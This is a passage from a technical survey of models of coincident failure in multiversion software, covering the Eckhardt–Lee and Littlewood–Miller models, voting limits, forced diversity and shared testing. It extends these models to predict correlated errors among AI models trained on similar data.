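where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. The failure probability of the whole system is the average of this over the demand profile, E[h(θ; N)]. For three versions h is 3θ² − 2θ³, which is Lyons and Vanderkulk's hardware formula written in terms of failure instead of success. Eckhardt and Lee's change is to apply it to each demand separately and then average, where the naive calculation averages first.

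With three versions, h is about 0.000003 on the ordinary demands and 0.352 on the hard ones. The vote fails with probability 0.0035, compared with 0.00499 for a single version and 0.00007 for three versions that fail independently. The table continues the calculation and adds a column with θ = 0.6 instead of 0.4 on the hard demands.

| Versions voting | Failures per million, θ = 0.4 on hard demands | Same single-version rate, independent failures | Failures per million, θ = 0.6 on hard demands |
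|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,990 | 4,990 | 6,990 |
| 3 | 3,523 | 74 | 6,483 |
| 5 | 3,174 | 1.2 | 6,826 |
| 7 | 2,898 | 0.02 | 7,102 |
| 21 | 1,744 | practically 0 | 8,256 |
| 101 | 209 | practically 0 | 9,791 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

In the first column, voting helps, but slowly. Going from three versions to seven removes less than a fifth of the failures. It would take more than 140 versions to reach the failure rate that the product rule predicts for three.

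Eckhardt and Lee had no data to estimate θ, so they too used invented distributions. In one of them, θ is zero on about 99% of demands and at most 0.1 on the rest, and a single version fails twice in 10,000 demands. A vote among five versions cuts the failure probability by a factor of about 100, but if the versions failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion demands takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough under independence. The independence calculation can therefore be badly wrong even when no demand is hard enough to make more than a tenth of versions fail.

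### The limit, and how voting does harm

The bottom row of the table follows from the law of large numbers. As N grows, the share of versions that are wrong on a given demand settles at θ(x). If θ(x) is below one half, the majority is eventually right on x. If it is above one half, the majority is eventually wrong. When it is exactly one half the vote is a coin toss, so

limit of P(vote fails) = P(θ > ½) + ½ P(θ = ½)

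As versions are added, a majority vote's failure probability approaches the share of demands that most of the population gets wrong, ignoring exact ties. This limit can be higher than a single version's failure probability. With θ = 0.6 on the hard demands, a single version is right on 40% of them, while a very large vote is right on almost none.

Counting the two kinds of demand separately shows how voting can do harm. In a million demands, a single version fails on 990 ordinary ones and 6,000 hard ones. A vote of three versions avoids 987 of the ordinary failures and adds 480 hard ones, so it is better than a single version. A vote of five avoids nearly all the ordinary failures but adds 826 hard ones, so it is still slightly better. A vote of seven adds 1,102 hard failures, more than the 990 ordinary failures it could avoid. A vote of seven or more is therefore worse than a single version,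 and three is the best number. Eckhardt and Lee construct a similar case in which seven versions do best and adding more makes the vote less reliable, though it stays better than a single version.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out exactly how fast these effects build up. Liu considers repeated answers from one AI model to the same question, where the chance of a correct answer differs between questions. The mathematics is the same, with the model's possible answers as the population and each answer as a version. In terms of θ, adding two versions to a vote of N changes its failure probability on a demand by

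h(θ; N + 2) − h(θ; N) = −(1 − 2θ) C(N, m) [θ(1 − θ)]ᵐ

Two more votes can change the result only if the existing vote is as close as possible and both new votes go to the losing side. The sign of 1 − 2θ determines the direction of the effect, so extra versions help where θ is below one half and hurt where it is above. Because θ(1 − θ) is greatest at one half and the formula raises it to a higher power with each addition, later additions matter mainly on demands where the population is nearly evenly split. The gain on very easy demands ends after the first few versions, while the loss at θ = 0.6 keeps growing. Liu shows that when θ is spread over enough values near one half, the curve can change direction infinitely often.

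If failures are independent, voting is worthwhile whenever the average failure probability is below one half. That is not enough in the Eckhardt–Lee model. The average in the second example was only 0.7%, yet a large enough vote would do worse than one version. Eckhardt and Lee give a sufficient condition for a vote of any odd size to be, on average, at least as good as one version. θ must be at least as likely to fall in any interval below one half as in the mirror-image interval above it, for example between 0.3 and 0.4 as between 0.6 and 0.7. This holds if θ never exceeds one half. It fails in the second example, where θ is 0.6 for 1% of demands and 0.4 for none. Votes of three and five still helped there, so a vote can be worthwhile even when the condition fails.

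This kind of harm is specific to voting. With θ = 0.6 on the hard demands, a one-out-of-two system fails on 3,601 demands per million, compared with 6,990 for a single version. Adding more versions lowers the failure rate further, towards the share of demands on which every possible version fails.

The harm also depends on wrong versions counting together against the right answer. If the system takes the most common answer instead of requiring a majority, the spread of wrong answers matters. Suppose three versions vote on a demand where θ is 0.6, with ties broken at random. If only one wrong answer is possible, the vote is right with probability 0.352, worse than the 0.4 of a single version. If the errors divide equally between two wrong answers, Liu's formula gives 0.424. As the number of versions grows, the first probability falls toward 0 and the second rises toward 1. The threshold of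 one half is therefore exact when outputs are yes-or-no or errors always coincide, but too pessimistic when errors are scattered and the most common answer wins.

### An average over versions nobody has written

All these probabilities are averages over the population, but an engineer has one particular set of versions. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs and five demands, in which a random program fails with probability 0.0058 and a random pair with probability 0.0037. Two of the four programs fail on the same demands, which have a total probability of 0.0085, so running them as a pair is no more reliable than running either alone. Another program fails only on a demand that the other three get right, so pairing it with any of them gives a system that never fails.

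Such lucky pairs do not contradict the theory. Eckhardt and Lee compare them to getting two heads from two coin tosses, which does not show that the coin is biased. Their model addresses the policy question of whether commissioning several versions is worthwhile over many projects. It does not give the reliability of a particular system. Littlewood and colleagues add that anyone guarding against an unacceptably bad system needs to know how widely pairs vary, which cannot be learned from a model of averages.

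Estimating θ for a demand takes many programs written to the same specification, because running one program on the demand produces only a 0 or a 1. Even 27 versions give an imprecise estimate. If the true value of θ is 0.4, the proportion failing in a sample of 27 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a sample could easily show more than half the versions failing. If θ is 0.001, the sample would almost always show no failures. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the variance cannot be estimated for a new project, which may have two or three versions. The model helps explain why failures coincide, but it does not give a figure for a particular system.

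The contest programs are numerous enough to be an exception, and van der Meulen used them to plot the first published difficulty functions, for two problems. For the problem with i and j, the 8,069 incorrect first submissions fell into 1,012 groups with different behaviour, but only a few groups were common, and a few bugs determined most of the shape of θ. The worked example has roughly the same structure, with a few widespread mistakes raising θ far above its usual level on certain demands. The programs were very short, and van der Meulen found that the shape of θ changed as their writers debugged them, so the plots are weak evidence of the size of θ in industrial software.

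Some quantities in the model can be estimated without knowing θ on any single demand. For example, the average rate at which pairs of versions fail together estimates E[θ²]. But the failure probability of a larger vote depends on more than the mean and variance of θ. Suppose θ is 0.8 on 0.1% of demands, 0.229 on another 1.83%, and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.00499 and a pair with probability 0.0016, just as in the first worked example. But a very large vote fails on 0.1% of demands, while in the first example it failed on none. This is one reason Eckhardt and Lee rejected an earlier model that summarized the dependence between versions in a single correlation factor.

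Liu proves more generally that with J answers to each question, an evaluator can work out how votes of up to J will perform, but not always how larger votes will. This is because two populations can produce exactly the same results with J answers and differ beyond that. More questions make the estimates more precise, but predicting larger votes requires more answers per question. No fixed set of vote sizes determines the limiting result as votes grow, since a θ just under one half and a θ just over it give almost the same results in any small vote but opposite results in a very large one.

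An upper bound on θ is sometimes easier to defend than a full description of it. If θ is never more than t, then θ² is never more than tθ, and a random pair fails with probability at most t × E[θ]. In the worked example this bound is 0.4 × 0.00499, or about 0.002, reasonably close to the true 0.0016. Littlewood and colleagues describe a bound of the same form for a model in which each potential fault is present or absent independently of the others. An assessor multiplies an upper bound on the failure probability of one version by the greatest probability that any one fault is present. The assessor must judge both figures but need not assume that the versions fail independently.

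The difficulty function depends on the population of versions as well as on the demands. Changing how teams write programs changes which programs they are likely to produce, and therefore which demands those programs tend to fail on. Eckhardt and Lee drew all their versions from a single population. If two versions come from different populations, the demands that are hard for one need not be hard for the other.

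## The Littlewood–Miller model: building versions by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions drawn from different populations. Each version is written under a *methodology*, the full set of constraints a project places on its programmers, such as the programming language and the testing regime. Methods A and B produce different mixtures of programs, so each has its own difficulty function. θA(x) is the probability that a random version from method A fails on demand x, and θB(x) is the same for method B.

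### Two difficulty functions

The teams still work in isolation. On a fixed demand x, a version from A and a version from B therefore both fail with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging over the demand profile gives E[θAθB]. The covariance of the two functions measures how far this departs from the product rule:

Cov(θA, θB) = E[(θA − E[θA])(θB − E[θB])]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves E[θAθB] − E[θA]E[θB], so

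P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance of θ, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If the methods differ, the covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. It is positive when demands that are harder than average for A tend to be harder than average for B too, and negative when they tend to be easier than average for B.

Suppose method A has the θ values from the Eckhardt–Lee example, 0.4 on 1% of demands and 0.001 on the rest. Method B has the same two values in the same proportions, but its hard 1% may be different demands from A's. However much the hard demands overlap, each version fails with probability 0.00499, so the product rule predicts 25 joint failures per million demands.

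| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Covariance | Joint failures per million | Compared with the product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.001576 | 1,601 | 64 times as many |
| Half | +0.000780 | 805 | 32 times as many |
| 1% | 0 | 25 | the same |
| None | −0.000016 | 9 | about a third as many |

In the last row, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the version from A has failed, the demand is probably one of A's hard ones, and versions from B rarely fail on those. The chance that the version from B also fails therefore drops from 0.5% to 0.18%.

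Negative covariance can prevent at most 25 joint failures per million demands here, because joint failures cannot fall below zero, whereas positive covariance can add nearly 1,600. Zero covariance is also difficult to reach. It requires B's hard demands to include no more of A's than chance would produce, which is 1%. If the overlap were 2%, the pair would already fail together 41 times per million. Most of the benefit of a second method therefore comes from reducing a large positive covariance. Halving the overlap halves the joint failures, although the pair still fails together far more often than independent versions would.

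An assessor who knew that the covariance was negative could use the product rule as a cautious estimate, since the true probability of joint failure would be lower. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real application.

### When a mixed pair wins

A project with two methods available can build both versions by A, both by B, or one by each. Let qAA, qBB and qAB be the joint failure probabilities of these pairs. A short proof relates them. The square of a number is never negative, so

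0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB] = qAA + qBB − 2qAB

and therefore

qAB ≤ (qAA + qBB)/2

Salako credits the first proof of the inequality to Lorenzo Strigini and uses the inequality in a doctoral thesis to advise an assessor who has no reason to prefer either method. Choosing AB is at least as good, on average, as tossing a coin between AA and BB. The average reduction in the probability that both versions fail is half the mean squared difference between the two difficulty functions, so it is zero only if the functions agree on every demand that occurs. If AA and BB are equally good, AB is at least as good as both.

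The inequality still allows AB to fail more often than the better of the two same-method pairs. If A has a lower θ than B on every demand, replacing one A version with a B version can only make the pair worse. The replacement can also make the pair worse when B fails mostly on demands where A is strong. Suppose θB is 0.5 on A's hard demands, 0.9 on another 5% of demands and 0.001 elsewhere. About 90% of B's failures then fall on demands that A's versions almost always get right. Yet the mixed pair fails on 2,046 demands per million, compared with 1,601 for two versions from A, because B is also worse than A on A's hard demands.

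A mixed pair can be less reliable than AA even when single versions from A and B are equally reliable. Let θB be 0.499 on A's hard 1% and zero on everything else. Versions from A and B now fail equally often, but the mixed pair fails on 1,996 demands per million, compared with 1,601 for AA. Littlewood and colleagues' review therefore overstates the case for mixing when it says that, for fixed version reliabilities, different methods always give a more reliable pair than a single method. The mixed pair is guaranteed to be better only when AA and BB are equally reliable as pairs.

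Two inferior methods can also make the best pair. If methods C and D each have a θ of 0.8 on a separate 1% of demands and 0.001 on the rest, each of their versions fails nearly twice as often as one of A's, but a CD pair fails on only 17 demands per million.

For larger systems that fail only if every version fails, Littlewood and Miller proved that a project should use all the available methods and divide the versions among them as evenly as possible, provided it has no reason to prefer one method or combination to another. With five versions and three methods (A, B and C), AABBC is better than AAABC.

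No such rule holds for voting. Littlewood and colleagues report that a vote among three methods can be worse than a vote among three versions from one method, which can be worse than a single version. For example, three groups of demands might each make up 1% of the profile. Method A has a θ of 0.9 on the first and second groups, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third, and no version fails anywhere else. Every version then fails on 1.8% of demands. A vote among three versions from A fails on 1.94%. A vote among one version from each method fails on 2.43%, because every hard demand is hard for two of the three voters. Mixing the same methods helps in a one-out-of-two system, where a mixed pair fails on 0.81% of demands and a pair from one method fails on 1.62%.

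### Differences by chance and by design

Under the Eckhardt–Lee model, versions differ only because different people happen to make different decisions. Littlewood and colleagues contrast this with *forced diversity*, where managers require the teams to work differently, for example by using different languages, algorithms or testing methods, as Airbus did for the A320's flight controls. Separating the teams makes their choices independent, but it does not change which demands are hard. Forced diversity is meant to make different demands hard for different teams.

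Under the model, it helps to choose two methods that are equally good on average but strong on different classes of demand. Project managers seldom know enough to do this. At best they know which mistakes a language or technique tends to prevent, not how often the remaining mistakes cause failures in use. A rule that removes many common faults may bring little benefit if those faults rarely cause failures. Decisions also interact, so a manager who knows how two languages differ and how two testing methods differ still doesn't know how the four combinations differ.

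Functional diversity goes further by giving the two channels different information. One channel of a reactor protection system might use temperature readings and the other pressure readings. Littlewood and colleagues analysed this arrangement in the same terms and concluded that the failures would probably still be positively correlated, because a dangerous event that is hard to recognize from temperature may also be hard to recognize from pressure. They still consider functional diversity a good way to pursue reliability, but not a reason to assume that the channels fail independently.

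### Exchanging programs and demands

Littlewood and Miller also found a precise duality between choosing a program and choosing a demand. It can be shown in a table with a row for every possible program and a column for every demand, containing a 1 wherever the program fails on the demand and a 0 elsewhere. The average of a column, weighted by each program's probability, is θ for that demand. The average of a row, weighted by the demand profile, is that program's failure probability. Both sets of averages have the same overall mean, and exchanging rows and columns turns a result about two programs on one demand into a result about one program on two demands.

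The earlier example with four possible programs illustrates the exchange. One program, with a 10% chance of being written, fails on 0.55% of demands. Two others, with a combined chance of 60%, each fail on 0.85%, and the last fails on 0.05%. The average is 0.58%, so the product rule gives a probability of 0.000034 that a random program will fail on both of two random demands. The actual probability is higher, 0.000046, because a first failure is evidence that the program is poor, just as one version's failure is evidence that the demand is hard. Using two methods corresponds to running one program under two demand profiles, for instance in a laboratory and then in service. Programs that do well in one setting may do badly in the other.

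*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same algebra to finding faults. It replaces demands with the faults in a program and versions with attempts to find them, so θA(i) becomes the probability that procedure A misses fault i. Applying A twice leaves more faults than the product rule predicts, because the faults A misses the first time tend to be hard for A. Applying A and then a different procedure B leaves a share E[θAθB] of the faults, which may be higher or lower than the product rule predicts.

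They could try this on data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained one group of computer science students to check code by reading it and another to test it by running it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers each examined two programs with eight planted faults apiece. The faults were taken from ones the researchers had seen at signalling contractors. The share of each group that missed a fault estimates θ for that fault.

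| Who looks for the faults | Share missed, program 1 | Share missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by the product rule | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The covariance was slightly positive in program 1 (+0.0040) and negative in program 2 (−0.0381). In program 2, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers missed another. The mixed pair did best in both programs, even though checkers were better than testers on their own, so mixing can help without negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues note that negative covariance guarantees only that the mixed pair does better than the worse of the two same-method pairs.

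Eight faults per program are too few to show whether positive or negative covariance is typical. The covariance may be negative where it is because checkers and testers had trouble with different types of fault. Checkers missed 70% of the faults in code that dealt with labels for parts of a train's route, while testers missed 29%. On the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. Covariance is easier to measure for fault finding than for whole programs, because dozens of people can search the same code.

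### Testing every version on the same cases

Both models describe finished versions, but most projects debug their versions before using them, often with a shared set of tests. Popov and Littlewood worked out how this testing affects a pair of versions if every failure that occurs in testing leads to a perfect correction. Let ξ(x, t) be the proportion of versions that still fail on demand x after testing with test set t. Its average over all the test sets the testers might have generated is ζ(x), the difficulty function after testing.

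If each version gets its own independently generated test set, two versions from the same method both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share a test set, the probability is the average of ξ(x, T)², where T is the random test set:

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

The shared tests remove the conditional independence that both models assume. If one tested version fails on x, that suggests the test set missed the relevant fault, so the other version is more likely to still have it.

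Suppose 40% of untested versions fail on some demand, and that half of all possible test sets expose the fault while the other half miss it. Before testing, a pair fails on that demand with probability 0.16. After testing, a single version fails with probability 0.2, whether the pair uses separate test sets or a shared one. The pair fails with probability 0.04 if the sets are separate and 0.08 if they are shared. Testing on a shared set still makes each version and the pair more reliable, but it lowers the pair's failure probability by a third less than testing on separate sets.

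Shared tests can still make sense when tests are hard to devise but easy to run, because the project can run both test sets on both versions. In the example, each version then fails with probability 0.1 and the pair with probability 0.04, so the pair is as reliable as with separate sets and the individual versions are more reliable. Separate sets make sense when generating tests takes little effort but running them takes so much that each version can go through only one set.

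When the versions come from different methods, the covariance between ξA and ξB over test sets replaces the variance. This covariance could be negative if test sets that are good at finding A's faults tend to miss B's. Testing both versions on a shared set would then produce a better pair than separate sets would. Popov and Littlewood do not know what conditions would make the covariance negative.

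Back-to-back testing, which compares the versions' outputs, carries a further risk because it cannot expose a wrong answer that the versions share. Testers don't need to know the right answer, since any disagreement shows that at least one version is wrong. In the worst case, versions that fail together always give the same output, so the testing removes only faults that the other version would have covered. Each version then improves but the pair does not, and after enough testing the two versions fail on exactly the same demands.

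Other contact between teams can act like a shared test. When one team finds an ambiguity in the specification and the managers send every team the same clarification, as Knight and Leveson did, all the versions improve on the same demands. A wrong clarification gives all the versions the same fault.

It is also unclear whether pairing helps more as versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues found that the more reliable versions in the Knight–Leveson data gained more from being combined. In the NASA data, however, combining versions helped least under the conditions of use where single versions did best.

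### The search for negative covariance

Littlewood and Miller looked for negative covariance in two sets of programs. The correlation between difficulty functions was positive in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment and negative in data from an experiment by Knight and Paul Ammann, who had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and it shows only that negative covariance can occur. The reactor protection programs that never failed together are also weak evidence, because they were particular pairs with particular faults switched on, while the model concerns all the programs that two methods might produce.

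In *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, Robert Feldt (1998) tested the theory on a larger scale by using genetic programming, a search procedure that writes programs by repeatedly recombining those that do best on a set of trials. The programs had to control the brakes of a system that stops aircraft on a runway with a cable. Feldt defined 29 methods by varying seven binary decisions, such as which trials guided the search and whether programs could use a subroutine. Each method produced 15 programs, and all 435 ran on the same 10,000 test cases.

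Littlewood and Miller proved that the more decisions two methods differ on, the less often their versions fail together, if the developer has no reason to prefer any method. On average, Feldt's programs followed this pattern. Two programs failed together on 5.09% of cases when they came from the same method, 4.82% when their methods differed in one decision, and 4.76% when their methods differed in two. The gain is small, and part of it may come from the calculation. The same-method figure is computed by squaring the share of a method's 15 programs that fail on a case, which pairs each program with itself one time in fifteen and so overstates how often two different programs from the same method fail together.

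The condition of having no preference never held. Joint failure rates for same-method pairs ranged from 3.71% to 6.36%. The lowest of these was below the rate for every pair of methods that differed in one decision, the best of which had a rate of 3.79%. A developer who knew which method was best would have done better to use it twice than to change one decision. Without that knowledge, mixing methods gave a lower joint failure rate on average, as the inequality for mixed pairs predicts.

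Results are similarly uneven for programs written by people. In *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012) used a large population of programs to test specific requirements meant to make versions differ. Some combinations of requirements produced much more reliable pairs than leaving the differences to chance. But the gains varied considerably between requirements and between programming problems, and the results did not support a general rule that more diversity is better.

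Without such a rule, a project would have to measure the covariance for its own two methods, which takes many versions from each. Littlewood and Miller's negative result came from 13 programs made by one method and 29 by the other, far more than an ordinary project would commission.

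## What the models predict for AI models trained on similar data

The Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models use a population from which versions are drawn, a demand profile, and a rule for marking each output right or wrong. Nothing in them is specific to programming, so AI models can take the place of programs once all three are clearly defined.

### From programs to trained models

A version is a trained model and its settings, such as its standing instructions. The population is the set of models that developers could produce with current data and methods. Like Eckhardt and Lee's population of programmers, it is partly hypothetical, because it includes models that training runs with other random seeds would have produced. A demand is a prompt or an image, and θ(x) is the probability that a model drawn from the population gets demand x wrong.

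The theory applies only once there is a rule for deciding which answers count as failures. A photograph in a test set has a label and a multiple-choice question has an answer key, but a request for advice has no single correct output, so someone has to supply the rule. Mistakes in the rule can look like coincident failures. If an answer key is wrong on 1% of questions, all the models that answer those questions correctly will be marked wrong on the same 1%.

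### Random sampling adds a second level

Unlike a finished program, a language model usually samples each word from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Let p_m(x) be the probability that model m fails on demand x. The difficulty function is the average of p_m(x) over the population of models.

Suppose a system puts each demand to two models drawn independently from the population. On demand x they both fail with probability θ(x)², as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Now suppose the system draws one model and asks it twice. Once the model and the demand are fixed, the two answers are independent, so both are wrong with probability p_m(x)². The average of this over models is

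E_m[p_m(x)²] = θ(x)² + Var_m(p_m(x))

where the variance measures how much models differ on that one demand. Averaging over the demand profile gives the two results:

P(two draws from one model both fail) = E[θ²] + E[Var_m(p_m(x))]

P(draws from two random models both fail) = E[θ²]

The first result has the same form as Popov and Littlewood's formula for two programs tested on the same cases, except that the choice of model replaces the choice of tests. A wrong answer is evidence that the demand is hard. If the same model answers again, its first wrong answer is also evidence that the model is bad at this demand.

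If all models have the same failure probability on each demand, the extra term is zero, and asking one model twice is as good as asking two different models. If every model always gives the same answer to the same demand, p_m(x) is 0 or 1, and two draws from one model fail together as often as one draw fails. This is the older case of running two copies of the same program.

Most systems should fall in between. In the earlier example, θ is 0.4 on 1% of demands and 0.001 on the rest. Suppose that on each hard demand half the models fail with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1, and that the models do not differ on ordinary demands. A single answer is then wrong on 4,990 demands per million. Two answers from the same model are both wrong on 2,501 per million, and two answers from different models are both wrong on 1,601.

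The difference between polling many models and polling one model repeatedly is far greater in large votes. A vote among enough different models gets the hard demands right, because θ is below one half. But if one model fails on a demand with probability 0.7, a vote among many of its answers is almost certain to fail. On average, the repeated vote is wrong on half of the hard demands, or 5,000 per million demands overall, which is no better than a single answer.

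### Why similar training would make failures coincide

Similar training could increase joint failures by raising the variance of θ, so that failures concentrate on the same demands, or by raising the covariance between two developers' difficulty functions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to one model that writes code and another that checks it. If both become more likely to fail as a shared underlying difficulty increases, the covariance cannot be negative. Choosing models from two vendors does not remove this shared difficulty, since vendors typically train on overlapping public text.

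Shared training text is the most obvious influence on whether models fail together. If a misconception is widespread online, or a subject barely appears there, models from every developer should tend to fail on it. Experiments on small classifiers support this. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured shared failure by dividing the rate at which every classifier in a group failed on the same person by the product of their individual failure rates. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio on three datasets. Building on the same pretrained model had mixed effects. Classifiers shared more failures when developers trained only a new final layer than when they adjusted the whole pretrained model.

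A controlled experiment also provides evidence that training text affects which tasks are hard for a language model. Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained matched pairs of small models, one on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the other on a mixture of dialogue, speech to children and simple prose. The models trained on the mixture did better in all 20 comparisons on a grammar test, while those trained on the encyclopedia did better in 18 of 20 comparisons on keeping track of objects as they move between boxes. Littlewood and Miller's forced diversity needs this pattern, in which different methods are strong on different demands. But the experiment did not count joint errors, and its models were trained on at most 37 million words each, while the largest models are trained on trillions. For large models, the claim that shared text leads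 to joint failure still rests mainly on argument. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for example, offers shared text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons why three companies' models make correlated forecasting errors, but does not test them separately.

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, passes on errors more directly. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, work out the simplest case, linear regression. A student's expected squared error is the sum of the teacher's own error, a term for randomness in the teacher's answers, and irreducible noise. All students of one teacher share the first term. In language models, the usual method of training on one sampled answer per question made each student's own answers less varied but left substantial differences between students of the same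 teacher. Repeated answers from one student may therefore be nearly identical.

*ErrOPD* (2026) planted errors in a teacher model to see which ones a student model would pick up. One teacher replaced the seventh item in a list of identifiers with a made-up string in 18.5% of its samples. Whether the student picked up an error depended on the training objective. Under one objective, the student learned to depart from the real identifiers but did not learn the teacher's string. The two models would then fail together but give different wrong answers. Distillation can transmit errors, but these experiments don't show how much of the error overlap between commercial models comes from it.

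The evidence on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is less direct. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that a model's repeated answers to open-ended prompts were already very similar after the first step of post-training. Adding a single training example that used a model's favorite metaphor for a topic raised that metaphor's share of answers to between 48% and 92%, while adding a single example of an implausible food metaphor had no effect. They conclude that post-training amplifies tendencies from the original text more easily than it creates new ones. If so, models from developers who use different post-training could still have similar weaknesses.

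*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) suggests the opposite. Two models with the same base weights but different post-training had almost unrelated preferences (correlation 0.05), while one of them correlated at about 0.6 with three models that shared none of its weights. The other model in the pair gave usable answers only 37% of the time, so the comparison is noisy. Neither study measured errors, so the effect of post-training on joint failure remains a conjecture.

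Post-training has a better-documented effect on repeated answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that ten samples from a base model, Qwen3-14B, fell into about nine distinct groups on average, compared with fewer than four for its instruction-tuned version. Another company's tuned model, Mistral-7B, still gave nearly eight. The two-level formula shows why this matters. On any demand, the variance of a single outcome splits into differences between models and randomness within them:

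θ(1 − θ) = Var_m(p_m) + E_m[p_m(1 − p_m)]

If post-training makes each model's success or failure more consistent without changing θ, the second term shrinks and the first must grow. Asking the same model twice then helps less, but asking two different models helps as much as before.

Developers also tune their models to the same public benchmarks. This tuning should have the same effect as the shared test sets in Popov and Littlewood's analysis, so single-model error rates would fall faster than joint error rates. Ghanem lists common evaluation suites among the things models share, but only argument supports the link between shared benchmarks and joint errors.

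Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that models whose open-ended writing had more similar patterns tended to share more wrong answers on unrelated benchmarks. This broader result is consistent with all these explanations, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

### Five predictions

The theory makes five predictions that researchers can check by running several models on the same questions.

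1. Two models will fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities. For models drawn at random from one population, any variation in θ is enough. For two developers with different difficulty functions, the covariance must be positive. With more than two models of unequal quality, the independent baseline is the calculation that Knight and Leveson used, which *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) extends to every possible number of failures.

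2. Gains from adding models will level off well before independence predicts. A majority vote cannot do better in the long run than the share of demands on which θ is above one half. Even a perfect method of choosing among the answers fails when every model is wrong, which happened on 5.2% of the problems that *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) put to 67 models.

3. Different models will fail together less often than repeats of one model of equal quality. For two particular models, the inequality for mixed pairs applies with p_A and p_B in place of θ_A and θ_B, so "equal quality" has to mean that the two repeated pairs fail equally often.

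4. A failure is more likely to be a joint failure on a hard input. Once one model has failed on x, another model drawn at random fails with probability θ(x). A fair test has to measure difficulty with models or people outside the pair, because otherwise the pair's own failures define the inputs as hard.

5. Voting will reduce accuracy on inputs that most models get wrong, unless their wrong answers are so scattered that the right one is still the most common.

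The fifth prediction limits the third. Suppose θ is 0.6 on some yes-or-no question and each model always gives the same answer to it. The majority of three votes from one random model is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority among three random models is wrong 64.8% of the time. Using different models normally helps a vote, but on questions that most models get wrong, it makes a wrong majority more likely.

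Confirming these predictions would not by itself show that similar training data is the cause, because joint failures, diminishing returns and harmful votes can all arise among human programmers, who share no training corpus in this sense. To attribute these effects to the data, a researcher has to compare models that share more of it with models that share less. Grouping questions by difficulty also helps. Among questions with nearly the same θ, random pairs should fail almost independently, so a pair that still fails together more often than expected must have something in common beyond a tendency to fail on the same hard questions.

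### Early tests on image classifiers

Researchers applied design diversity to image classifiers before large language models were widely used. In 2019 Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, proposed running several trained models side by side. Machida noted that a model learns from examples instead of being programmed from a specification, so its errors come mainly from its training data and learning algorithm.

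The proposal measures overlapping errors with a quantity called α. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of inputs on which two models fail, then

α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / min(|E₁|, |E₂|)

The factor α is the share of the better model's errors that the other model also makes. If the better model fails with probability f₁, a one-out-of-two system fails with probability αf₁. If the models fail independently, α equals the weaker model's failure probability rather than 0, so α means little unless the error rates are reported with it.

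A second quantity, β, is the probability that a model fails on a second view of a scene, such as an image from another camera, after failing on the first. Using two views resembles functional diversity in reactor protection. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of inputs, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. Two models given the same image then both fail 10% of the time, one model given two images fails on both 8% of the time, and two models given different images both fail 5.5% of the time.

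Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* measured how often different classifiers misread the same handwritten digits. A convolutional neural network, a random forest of decision trees and a support vector machine all learned from the same 60,000 examples. On 10,000 new digits, they made 109, 293 and 296 errors respectively. The network and the forest both misread 82 digits, compared with about three if their errors had been independent. The forest therefore misread three quarters of the digits that the network misread, although the two methods work very differently.

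| Digits out of 10,000 | Expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Network and forest both wrong | 3 | 82 |
| Network and support vector machine both wrong | 3 | 73 |
| Forest and support vector machine both wrong | 9 | 170 |
| All three wrong | 0.1 | 66 |
| At least two wrong, so the vote fails | 15 | 193 |

The vote did better than either of the weaker classifiers but worse than the network alone. Machida shows that a vote of three beats its best member when the inputs on which only the best model is wrong outnumber those on which only it is right. Here there were 20 of the first kind and 104 of the second. A vote of three neural networks with different architectures and more equal error rates came closer to beating its best member. By the printed counts, it would have failed on 90 digits, against 89 for the best network.

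These results support the first prediction, but they do not show that shared data caused the overlap, because any model can classify a badly written 4 as a 9, whatever its training data.

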